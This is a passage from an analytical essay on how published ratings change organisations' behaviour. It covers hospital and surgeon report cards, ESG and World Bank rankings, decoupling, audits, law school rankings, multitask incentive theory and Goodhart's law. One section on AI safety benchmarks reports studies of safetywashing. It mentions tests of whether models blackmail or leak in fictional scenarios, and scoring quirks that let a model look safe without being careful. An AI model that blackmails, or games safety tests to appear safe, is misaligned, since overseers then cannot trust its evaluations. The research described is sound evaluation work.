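The report did affect hospitals' reputations. Before it came out, 40% of the people surveyed could correctly name a low-rated hospital. Among those exposed to the report, 63% could do so soon afterwards and 46% two years later. Hospital managers told the researchers they expected the report to affect their public image but not their share of patients. A hospital's image can matter for donations, recruitment and professional pride. In this case, reputation seems a likelier motive than competition for patients.

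Managers could react to the score without accepting it. Staff at hospitals in the public report thought it less valid than staff elsewhere did, and those at the worst-scoring hospitals in the report thought it least valid. When the publicly reported hospitals explained how they expected to raise their scores, 62% mentioned work on quality, but 15% expected to improve only by changing how they coded cases.

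### Surgeons and the sickest patients

Bypass surgery, in which a surgeon reroutes blood around blocked arteries to the heart, seems ideal for a public score because the outcome is clear. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for the operation in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were.

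Early studies of New York's hospital and surgeon ratings found large improvements in care, and some found that highly rated hospitals and surgeons gained patients. But these studies counted only patients who were operated on. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, point out that surgeons can also lower their patients' death rate by turning away very ill people.

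A hospital's published death rate for surgery can fall while more of its patients die. In a made-up example, a hospital has 100 heart patients, half of them very ill. Surgery kills 1% of the healthier patients and 10% of the very ill ones, but 20% of the very ill die without it. If surgeons operate on everyone, 5.5% of the patients die. If they refuse the very ill, the published death rate falls to 1%, but deaths among all 100 patients rise to 10.5%.

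Adjusting surgeons' scores for their patients' illness only partly removes the temptation to favour healthier patients. Surgeons see things about a patient that no database records, so they can pick those likely to do better than the adjustment predicts. Weak surgeons have a further reason to prefer healthy patients, since almost any surgeon gets good results with them. And because each surgeon does relatively few operations, a few unlucky deaths can ruin a reputation even if the adjustment is right on average.

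To avoid this selection, Dranove and colleagues studied elderly Americans admitted to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994. A heart attack is an emergency, so a report card should hardly affect who is admitted. They compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states.

Dranove and colleagues found some support for publishing report cards, because patients became better matched to hospitals, as they should if the sickest seek out the best surgeons. But bypass surgery shifted from sicker patients towards healthier ones, costs rose, and health outcomes got worse, especially for the sickest. According to a University of Bristol summary of the study, severely ill patients received less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

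Doctors' accounts fit this explanation. In an earlier survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of report cards, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. But the data in the study by Dranove and colleagues end in 1994, only two years after Pennsylvania's first report. Improving a surgical team takes longer than turning patients away, so a short study may miss some of the benefit.

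### Companies rated on pollution

Ratings of companies' environmental records are meant mostly for investors. KLD, an American agency that rated companies for socially responsible investors, decided to cover many more firms, so some received their first rating regardless of what they had recently done. Chatterji and Toffel (2010) used this expansion in *How firms respond to being rated*.

Companies that received poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than other companies did. The difference came mainly from companies in highly regulated industries and those with cheap ways to improve. This fits the argument for publishing ratings, since a bad rating gives a company a reason to change only if keeping the rating would hurt it more than changing would.

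Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley found a broader response. They tracked toxic emissions at companies that KLD began rating between 2001 and 2004 and at companies that stayed unrated. Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters* reports that being rated prompted companies to cut emissions, whatever their rating, and that they cut more when more of their peers were rated too. Companies seem to respond to comparison with competitors as well as to shame.

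KLD listed environmental "concerns" and "strengths" separately in these ratings, and investors could learn more from the concerns. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2007), in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, found that concerns summarised past performance fairly well and that firms with more of them polluted slightly more in later years. Strengths did not predict pollution or rule violations, so choosing companies for their strengths would not have led investors to cleaner ones.

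A good rating can make a company behave worse. Companies rated as generous to charity later gave less, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022). The researchers suspect that managers worried about looking careless with shareholders' money and wanted to avoid the extra attention. Financial analysts and large investors did penalise companies with favourable ratings, although they reacted more slowly than the companies did. The argument for publishing scores assumes that the audience wants more of what they measure, but these analysts and investors, an important part of the audience, apparently wanted companies to give less.

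### The World Bank's ranking of governments

The World Bank tried to put the same kind of pressure on governments. Its *Doing Business* report, first published in 2003, compared how easily a typical local company could start up, pay taxes, enforce a contract and so on under each country's rules. In 2005 the bank began combining the results into a single ranking, which eventually covered 190 economies.

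In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) found that governments responded to being publicly ranked by the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index and chose reforms strategically to improve their position. Their survey experiment with professional investors also found that a country's rank influenced how investors saw its opportunities. Governments therefore had some reason to think that a better rank would attract money, and leaders could use it at home as proof of success.

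India was one of their main examples. Narendra Modi's government aimed to reach the top 50 and made ministries responsible for particular indicators. India rose from 142nd place in the 2015 report to 63rd in the 2020 report. But Wadhwa and Sandefur (2018), of the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, argued that changes in the bank's method, rather than reforms, explained India's jump from 130th to 100th in a single year. The ranking also used only Mumbai and Delhi to represent the whole country.

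It is also unclear how much companies gained when governments changed the rules. The bank asked lawyers and other experts how long a procedure would take for a standard company that followed the law. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2015), in *How Business Is Done in the Developing World*, compared those answers with the times companies reported in surveys and found almost no relationship. Many companies got permits much faster than the official procedure implied, presumably through connections or bribes. A government could therefore climb the ranking by shortening a procedure that many companies had never followed.

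The bank discontinued *Doing Business* in September 2021 because of irregularities in how its own staff had handled the data. It had suspended the report in August 2020 after finding irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions that affected the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the bank's board and reported, the same month the ranking ended, that staff had altered China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from the bank's leadership, which raised China from 85th place to 78th. Kristalina Georgieva, the bank's chief executive at the time of the changes, disputed the findings about her role.

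Campbell's examples of corrupted indicators were mostly of people falsifying their own figures, but here the pressure was on the World Bank, which produced the ranking. China was both a shareholder of the bank and a country it ranked, and the bank was then asking its shareholders for more capital.

The successor, *Business Ready*, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It gives separate scores for a country's laws, its public services and how efficiently things work in practice, and it surveys companies as well as experts. It has no overall ranking, so there is less to gain from altering a few figures. This may also weaken the pressure to reform, because a prime minister can't promise voters a place in the top 50.

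### When publication helps

After the Wisconsin study, Hibbard and colleagues suggested three conditions for a public report to work. It must reach a wide audience, hospitals must expect another within a year or two, and readers must be able to see immediately who did well and who did badly. These conditions are sensible for getting a response, but visibility gives organisations the same incentive to earn a better score honestly as to get one some other way. *Doing Business* met all three, and New York's surgeons also knew that their results would be published again.

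How rated organisations respond depends largely on the easiest way to raise the score. A Wisconsin hospital with too many haemorrhages could adopt known methods of preventing them. A surgeon could refuse a high-risk patient, and a government could rewrite a procedure that companies already avoided. Publication is more likely to help if real improvement is feasible and the rated organisation can't choose which cases count. Evidence from outside the scoring system also helps, such as illness records to compare with inspectors' grades. Indices that grade technology companies on their published policies often lack such a check.

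Publishing scores works best when the audience agrees on what it wants. Leslie made this point about his own restaurant study in an article from Stanford GSB (2005). Hardly anyone prefers a dirty kitchen, but some people want the cheapest health insurer and others want the best care at any price. Leslie warned that insurers given a single grade might try to raise it even if the criteria were wrong for them.

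Even a good score improves only part of an organisation's work. The Wisconsin hospitals in the public report did more than other hospitals about obstetrics and heart care, but they put most of their effort into the same areas as the others, such as pain control and preventing falls. When Wisconsin later published results for groups of doctors, the Commonwealth Fund reported improvements in many areas, including cholesterol control and breast cancer screening. But the doctors said they could act on only some of the published measures and had to choose which to work on first.

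## The view that ratings change display more than practice

An organisation with a poor rating can often improve it without changing its daily work. It can publish a policy, put someone in charge of it and issue an annual report, and its score will rise if the rater gives points for these things. People who think ratings mainly change display expect this response to be common. The World Bank's Doing Business ranking, which rewarded governments for changing rules that many companies ignored, is some evidence for their view.

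On this view, ratings can change display more than practice even when managers are honest. An organisation has to get its work done and also satisfy outsiders who want signs of responsible conduct, and those signs may not help with the work.

### Why organisations separate policy from practice

The theory of decoupling comes from *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977). The two sociologists asked why modern organisations have so many departments, programmes and written procedures when researchers kept finding that staff broke the rules and left decisions unimplemented. They argued that much of this formal structure exists because outsiders expect it, whereas the usual explanation was that it coordinates complicated work. A company with a personnel department and a research unit looks modern and responsible, which helps it attract support and defend itself against claims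 of negligence. In another of their examples, organisations added safety and pollution programmes once these had become public issues with their own laws and professions.

These structures can get in the way of the work. A government curriculum may not suit the pupils in a particular school, and outside groups may make incompatible demands. If managers enforced every rule, the work would suffer, and close inspection would document the failures. So the organisation keeps the structure for outsiders to see and lets its staff work around it.

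Meyer and Rowan describe several signs that an organisation's display has separated from its practice. Its goals become vague and name activities rather than results, so a hospital aims to treat patients rather than cure them. It keeps performance data out of view. Managers leave the work to professionals without checking it, and inspections become ceremonial. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and trustees often accept credentials and broad goals at face value, because doing so is more predictable than inspecting the work.

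Decoupling may do some good, since a teacher who quietly ignores an unsuitable curriculum may teach better. Meyer and Rowan took no position on its overall effect. Their paper presents a theory with illustrations and doesn't measure how common decoupling is. But the theory does predict that organisations will decouple more when their output is hard for outsiders to judge. Buyers can tell whether a lorry runs, but it is much harder to tell whether an AI developer has made a disaster less likely, so the theory gives reason to look for decoupling in AI safety.

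### Audits that reward being auditable

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made a related argument about inspection in *The Audit Society*, his 1997 book on the spread of auditing through British public services. He wrote that an organisation's effectiveness is "not so much verified as constructed around the audit process itself" (quoted in Times Higher Education, *In checking, we trust*).

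Suppose an auditor has to judge the teaching in a university department. Good teaching is hard to observe, so the auditor checks whether the department has a system for monitoring it. The department sets one up, keeps the right records and passes. People then treat the pass as evidence of good teaching, although the auditor has confirmed only that the monitoring system exists.

Organisation theorists use the term "means-ends decoupling" for cases where people carry out a policy faithfully but the policy does little for its purpose. An AI developer's safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The developer could run every test in the framework and still be no safer if the tests miss the danger. Someone who checked only whether the company had followed its policy would find nothing wrong.

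Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, asks why auditing keeps spreading despite widespread criticism. His answer centres on the audit trail, the series of records that connects an activity to the final account of it. He argues that people who produce these records every year come to treat the account as a plain fact about performance, even if they know what it leaves out, and take the habit into new areas. For example, British universities already reported on the quality of their research and teaching, and now must also report on the social and economic impact of their research.

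Power does not think this always does harm, because a value that nobody records may have little influence inside an organisation. He cites the accounting scholar Anthony Hopwood, who argued that the cost of patient care was just an economists' idea until accountants made it an organisational fact. A safety scorecard might similarly give a company's safety staff evidence to cite when they ask for money. A policy that began as display could then gradually change practice, so comparing the two at a single point in time would be less informative than it seems.

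### Why law schools could not keep rankings at a distance

Sauder and Espeland (2009), in *The discipline of rankings*, found that law schools could not keep the U.S. News ranking from affecting admissions, careers advice and budgets. Law schools should have been good at decoupling, because the quality of legal education is hard to judge and most deans disliked the ranking. The schools could have assigned a few administrators to deal with the magazine while everyone else carried on as before, a kind of protection that Sauder and Espeland call buffering.

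Their explanation draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who wrote about how prisons, armies and schools discipline people. His best-known example is a prison designed by Jeremy Bentham, in which guards in a central tower can see into every cell but the inmates can't see the guards. The inmates never know when they are being watched, so they have to behave as if they always are.

Applicants, alumni, trustees and employers monitored law schools, and the schools monitored each other. A school can prepare for an inspector's visit and relax afterwards, but its rank stays public all year, and its next rank depends on what it does in the meantime.

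Sauder and Espeland combine surveillance with what Foucault called normalisation, judging everyone against a common standard until people see any distance from it as a defect. The ranking gave every school a position relative to all the others. Staff who disagreed with the criteria still learned to see a lower figure as a failure. A careers adviser who believes the job is to raise the employment rate will act on the ranking without a dean enforcing it.

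Buffering therefore depends on whether staff still regard the measure as someone else's, as well as on how hard outsiders push and how much the organisation can hide. Sauder and Espeland name three things that made law school staff internalise rankings: the anxiety that rankings caused, their appeal to administrators who thought they could manipulate them, and resistance. Resistance can have this effect because a dean who wants to attack or game a formula has to study it closely.

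AI developers share some of these conditions but not others.

| What undermined buffering at law schools | Whether AI developers face it |
|---|---|
| Outsiders watched the rank all year and acted on it | Leaderboards change constantly, but safety grades come out about twice a year and probably sway few customers |
| Schools could not hide much of what the ranking counted | Safety graders rely heavily on what companies choose to disclose |
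| One formula set the standard for everyone | Several raters measure different things |
| Administrators hoped to gain from a better rank | Companies can advertise a high position or grade |
| Staff made the standard their own | Hard to see from outside, and safety staff may have stricter standards than the graders |

This comparison suggests that leaderboards are harder than safety scorecards to keep from affecting a company's practices. A scorecard could still have a strong effect inside a company where many employees care about safety, since a bad grade may embarrass them even if customers ignore it.

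Law schools' response to rankings is good evidence that organisations cannot always decouple what they display from what they do. The schools moved scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores, though few people would call that better legal education. The case is much weaker evidence that ratings improve conduct, because a rating can change practice deeply and for the worse.

### Safetywashing

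Critics of AI developers also apply the display argument to test results. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting an ordinary improvement in a model's capabilities as progress on safety. This can happen even when the developer follows its policies and the score is accurate, but it gives outsiders the impression that the developer has done something extra to make the model safe.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how easily this could happen. They gave 26 chat models 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score.

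Ren and colleagues then compared the order of the models by capability with their order on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two orders were identical, and −100% that one was the reverse of the other. The capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability at a similar level is hardly distinct from a capability test. The researchers treated any correlation below 40% as low.

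| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts meant to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
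| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability and training compute. A developer could expect a better score on ETHICS or TruthfulQA just from training a larger model. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise wrongdoing, not whether it will avoid it. The weapons result follows almost automatically from the scoring, because a model that knows more biology will usually know more dangerous biology.

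The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of test. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because it also rewards accuracy, the first model scores 0.24 and the second 0.09. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

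A high correlation between a safety benchmark and general capability makes a better score weaker evidence of special effort on safety. The improvement may still be real, since a more capable model may repeat fewer misconceptions, and its users benefit whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues think developers should claim progress on safety only if safety improves by more than the general advance in capability would explain. A low correlation does not make a benchmark good either, since random scores would also have a low correlation.

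The study also gives better evidence of the opportunity to safetywash than of the motive, because it measured benchmarks rather than intentions. Ren and colleagues suggest that companies safetywash for public relations, and that researchers do it to win grants or because people assume that anything from a safety team is safety research. Their most concrete example is Google DeepMind, which reported results from part of a bias test called BBQ as a safety measure. The test's designers had included that part to check ordinary question answering, and it had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

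### What later tests found

In a larger study that also included BBQ, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model may answer John, but so may a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their results on reasoning tests than with their results on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a commercial model.

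Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models quite differently. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with each other, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The pattern held for models released before and after October 2024. The tests may still be well made, because "bias" may cover several different things. But a developer that reports one bias score tells readers little about the other things the word covers.

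Tests of models acting as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, give less support to the idea that safety scores just measure capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' tendency to choose dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety and their standing on a popular leaderboard.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models and found that those with higher scores on two knowledge tests tended to complete more customer service tasks (correlation 0.60). Knowledge scores had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When the researchers tested about 40 models, these last two figures changed to −0.16 and 0.34, so neither is stable enough to support a general rule. Models from different companies still differed in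 safety when their knowledge scores were similar, which suggests that developers' choices matter, although the knowledge tests may miss other relevant abilities.

Wang and colleagues also found ways for a model to look safe without being careful. In the R-Judge benchmark, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right 52.7% of the time. The benchmark's headline score combines those two rates and gives the program 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models. Another benchmark, AgentHarm, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. The small model Llama-3.1-8B ranked first on it, and may have done so partly because it wasn't capable enough to complete the harmful tasks.

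Safety tests can still reveal large differences between models. Scores on *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored slightly below its non-reasoning V3.2, though a single pair can't settle whether reasoning helps. The evidence since 2024 supports the claim that some safety benchmarks, but not all, measure capability, and a reader usually can't tell which do from their names. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and recommended connecting each more explicitly to the risk it is meant to measure.

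### How to tell real change from display

A new policy or a better score can reflect real change or display, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as how much a company spends on safety. If a developer promises more safety testing but gives its testers no more staff, computing power or time before a release, the promise has probably changed little. Spending should be compared with the company's growth, since a safety budget can double while its share of total spending falls. Indices such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, can help only if companies disclose these figures. Even high spending is not sufficient evidence, because the tests it funds may miss the danger.

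Authority is harder to fake than spending. A safety team that can only advise the chief executive has less power than one that can stop a release, whatever the organisation chart shows. Outsiders would want to know who can overrule the team, and whether it has ever delayed a model that the company wanted to sell. If it never has, every model may have been safe enough, or staff may have been afraid to object. The evidence that the team has real authority is stronger if the company wrote down in advance which test results would block a release, because vague criteria let it decide afterwards that a model has passed.

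The best evidence comes when a promise becomes hard to keep. A company can easily promise to pause development while its models are far from the danger threshold, but keeping that promise is much harder once a model has crossed the threshold and a competitor is about to release something similar. Some developers have already weakened such promises. A company that pauses once its model has crossed the threshold has shown that its policy affects its decisions. One that rewrites the policy may have learned that the old threshold was badly chosen, but outsiders have reason to doubt this if the new rule permits the release and the company can't point to new evidence about the risk.

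## When work on scored items improves what the score stands for

A company needs staff time to improve its safety grade. It can hire people, move staff from ungraded work, or have existing staff improve the documents that graders read. People who defend public ratings are mostly thinking of extra work. Those who think rankings remake a field expect companies to take time from unranked work, much as law schools took scholarship money from students who needed it. Those who think ratings mainly change how organisations present themselves expect better documents.

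All of this can happen in the same company in the same year, so the views differ mainly on how much of each happens. An economic model from 1991 and a computer science model from 2018 help show which amounts matter.

### Paying for some tasks and not others

Economists used to study incentives with models in which a worker had one task, so a stronger reward brought more work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gave the worker several tasks. Its opening example was a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop creative thinking, curiosity and good writing to drill the basic skills on the test.

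Suppose a teacher spends t₁ hours on basic skills, which a test measures, and t₂ hours on creative thinking, which it doesn't. The teaching is worth B(t₁, t₂) to the school, and C(t₁, t₂) is the teacher's burden in time and fatigue. The school pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each hour's worth of measured results. The teacher chooses the hours that maximise αt₁ − C(t₁, t₂), and teaches some creative thinking without a bonus because it is enjoyable up to a point.

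The effect of a bigger bonus on creative thinking depends on whether the two tasks compete. They compete if more work on one makes an hour of the other more tiring, as it will when the day is already full. Let k be the hours of creative thinking that the teacher gives up for each extra hour of basic skills. (In the model, k is C₁₂/C₂₂, where C₁₂ is how much harder one task becomes when the teacher does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly creative teaching becomes tiring in itself.) If test scores reflect teaching accurately, the best bonus is

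α = B₁ − kB₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of one more hour of each task. The school should pay what the extra hour of basic skills is worth, minus what the lost creative teaching was worth. If those hours are worth 3 and 4, and each extra hour of basic skills displaces half an hour of creative thinking, the best bonus is 3 − 2 = 1. If it displaces a full hour, the answer is −1, and the school would be better off discouraging work on the test. But k can also be negative, because some tasks make others easier, and then the school should pay more than B₁. The full formula lowers the bonus further when scores depend partly on luck and the teacher dislikes risk.

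Homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and a deadline is easy to check. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder who will do a certain amount of work for a fixed price and doesn't mind how to divide it between speed and care. Even a small bonus for speed would lead this builder to put all of the effort into speed. If a careless job is worthless to the homeowner, it is best to pay a fixed price with no bonus.

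Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite evidence from business. Studies found that electronics firms were more likely to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents on commission, when each person's sales were hard to measure. Managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically got no bonus tied to sales or profit, while franchisees running nearly identical restaurants kept at least 90% of any extra sales. The franchisees owned the long-term value of the business, so they had a reason to look after it as well as make sales.

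This evidence concerns pay, and public raters have less control over the incentives they create than employers do. An employer who notices that a bonus is doing harm can reduce it. A magazine or nonprofit chooses what to count, but applicants, customers and journalists determine how much an organisation gains from a good result. The rater may therefore create a much stronger incentive than it intended, and can't easily weaken it.

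### A worked example

Suppose an AI developer's safety depends on s, the weekly hours its staff spend on work that a scorecard counts, and u, the hours they spend on safety work that it doesn't count. Running a standard test for dangerous capabilities might be scored work. Investigating a strange result that no standard test covers might be unscored. Let

safety = 10√s + 10√u

With the square roots, each extra hour of one kind of work adds less than the hour before. Suppose also that the company's score is 10 times the square root of the hours it seems to spend on scored work, and that graders can't tell real work from polished documents. The numbers are invented, but they let us compare different reactions to the same scorecard.

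| Company's reaction | Real scored work | Polishing documents | Unscored work | Score | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 50 | 70.7 | 141.4 |
| Moves hours | 90 | 0 | 10 | 94.9 | 126.5 |
| Moves some hours and adds others | 120 | 0 | 30 | 109.5 | 164.3 |
| Same hours, but half the scored time goes on documents | 60 | 60 | 30 | 109.5 | 132.2 |

The score rises whenever the company reacts, but safety rises in only one case. The last two companies get the same score even though one has become safer and the other less safe.

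The result depends on three quantities. New effort is the hours the company adds, which is 50 in the last two rows. Moved effort is the hours it takes from unscored work, which is 40 in the second row and 20 in the last two. Display effort is the hours that raise the score without making anything safer, such as the 60 hours of polishing in the last row. With 50 new hours and 20 moved hours, the company can spend about 45 hours on display before it becomes less safe than at the start.

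For small changes there is a simple rule. If an extra hour of scored work adds a to safety and an extra hour of unscored work adds b, then n new hours, m moved hours and d display hours change safety by about

a(n + m − d) − bm

If a company was already dividing its time well, a equals b, so the moved hours cancel out and the scorecard helps if new effort exceeds display effort. In the example, moving 10 hours from an even split lowers safety only from 141.4 to 140.7. Moving hours does more damage as unscored work becomes scarce. At 90 scored hours and 10 unscored hours, another hour of unscored work would add three times as much as another hour of scored work.

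Moving effort to scored work can also improve safety. A company that began with 10 scored hours and 90 unscored ones would raise its safety from 126.5 to 141.4 by moving 40 hours. A scorecard is therefore more useful when it counts things that companies neglect, and more dangerous when it counts only things they already do. Graders who have never worked at an AI developer may find it hard to know which things companies neglect.

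The example is fairly favourable to scorecards because it assumes one kind of work can make up for the other. If safety requires both, as the builder's job requires both speed and care, a better formula might multiply them. With safety proportional to √(s × u), moving from 50 hours of each to 90 scored and 10 unscored lowers safety by 40%, compared with 11% in the original version. But scored and unscored work may help each other. Engineers who build good software for running the standard tests can also use it to investigate strange results, so a scorecard may increase work that it doesn't count.

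There is evidence of each reaction outside AI. The Wisconsin hospitals in the public report seem to have added effort, since they did more about obstetrics while still working on much the same other problems as unrated hospitals. Teachers under pressure from test scores have reacted in all three ways. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) quotes the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who lists seven kinds of test preparation. Supporters of the tests want three of them, which are working harder, working more effectively and teaching more. Another is "reallocation", or moved effort, and the last two are coaching and cheating.

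### When a rater can get real work

Kleinberg and Raghavan, two computer scientists, asked when an evaluator can choose a scoring rule that makes honest work the best way to get a high score. In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions. The evaluator can't see the effort, only features such as test and homework marks. Each feature rises with effort on certain actions, at a rate that depends on the action. In a rating of organisations, the features are the indicators.

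In their example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 units to the test result, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework result, and an hour of studying adds 2 to both. Cheating is the quickest way to raise the test result, and copying is the quickest way to raise the homework result. But if the grade is the sum of the two results, studying raises it fastest, because an hour of studying adds 4 to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 3.

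But getting the same results as an hour of studying would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. The teacher can therefore encourage studying by counting both results. If each makes up half the grade and marks rise in proportion to effort, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. In this simple case, studying raises the grade fastest as long as the test counts for between a third and two-thirds of it, but cheating does if the test counts for everything.

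If cheating and copying each added 5 units an hour, the student could get the same marks from 48 minutes of cheating and copying as from an hour of studying, and use the other 12 minutes to raise the marks further. No choice of weights would then make studying worthwhile.

The general result uses a quantity called substitutability, written κ. An action's κ is the fewest total hours, spent on any mix of actions, that would raise every feature at least as much as one hour of that action does. It can't be more than 1, because an hour of the action itself is always enough. For studying, κ is 1 in the original example and 0.8 when dishonest work adds 5 units an hour.

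Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if κ is below 1, no monotone rule (roughly, one that never lowers the score when a feature improves) will lead someone who wants the highest score to choose the action. If κ equals 1, a simple weighted sum of the features can make it best to spend the whole budget on that action. They also extended the theorem to combinations of actions. An evaluator who can't induce honest work with a weighted sum therefore can't do it with a more complicated monotone formula either.

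The size of a company's budget does not affect whether a score can induce honest work, though it may affect which weights are needed. A rich company is therefore no more likely than a poor one to do honest work for the sake of its score, if both face the same exchange rates between honest work and gaming.

Kleinberg and Raghavan also discuss a site that ranks restaurants by their reviews and number of visitors. An owner can buy fake reviews or pay people to check in, but better food improves both measures. Similarly, serious testing might improve both an AI developer's published reports and the results outside testers get from its models, while polishing the reports would improve only the reports.

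Work that affects no indicator has a κ of zero, because a company can have the same effect on the score by doing nothing. A scorecard can't induce such work, whatever weights it uses. In the example, the unscored work is investigating strange results, which companies will do only if they have some other reason to, such as their own employees' concern about safety. The only way the theorem offers to protect this work is to find an indicator that it affects.

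The theorem also assumes that the evaluator knows all the exchange rates. A teacher may have some idea how long it takes to copy homework, but graders of AI developers can hardly know how the hours a company needs to write a convincing policy compare with the hours it needs to carry it out. The model also assumes that everyone wants the highest possible score. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) instead models people who want only a good chance of passing and may not fully understand the scoring rule. That may better describe a company that wants to avoid an embarrassing grade and has little interest in being first.

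### Failures without gaming

Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 paper divides the failures known as Goodhart's law into four kinds, two of which, the adversarial and the causal, largely overlap with display effort. The adversarial kind is gaming. In the causal kind, the measure and the goal are correlated, but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. For example, careful companies may publish detailed safety policies, but publishing one wouldn't make a careless company careful.

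The regressional kind is different because it can occur even if nobody reacts to the measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height is only imperfectly related to ability, so the tallest candidates are usually not the best players. Similarly, an organisation at the top of a ranking is probably there partly because of errors in its favour, and is likely to be less impressive than its score suggests.

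In the extremal kind, a relationship that holds within the usual range breaks down outside it. Among ordinary people, being taller helps at basketball, but the tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, needed leg braces to walk. This failure is harder to anticipate because data from the usual range may not reveal it.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether pushing a measure too far is merely useless or harmful depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. If such discrepancies are common enough, pursuing an extreme score can worsen results on the true goal. The worked example above may be too optimistic, because it assumes that an extra hour of scored work never does harm in itself.

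### Perplexity as a limit on AI progress

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI developers use a single measure, based on log-perplexity, to help decide when to slow down. A language model assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next in a text. Its log-perplexity, or loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, so a lower number means better prediction. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one half would score 0.69 with natural logarithms.

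OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured before the later stages of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation nonprofit METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

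Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. He expected models to gain further transformative abilities when their loss reached about 0.68 to 0.70, but didn't know which ones. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November and called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say in their post where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

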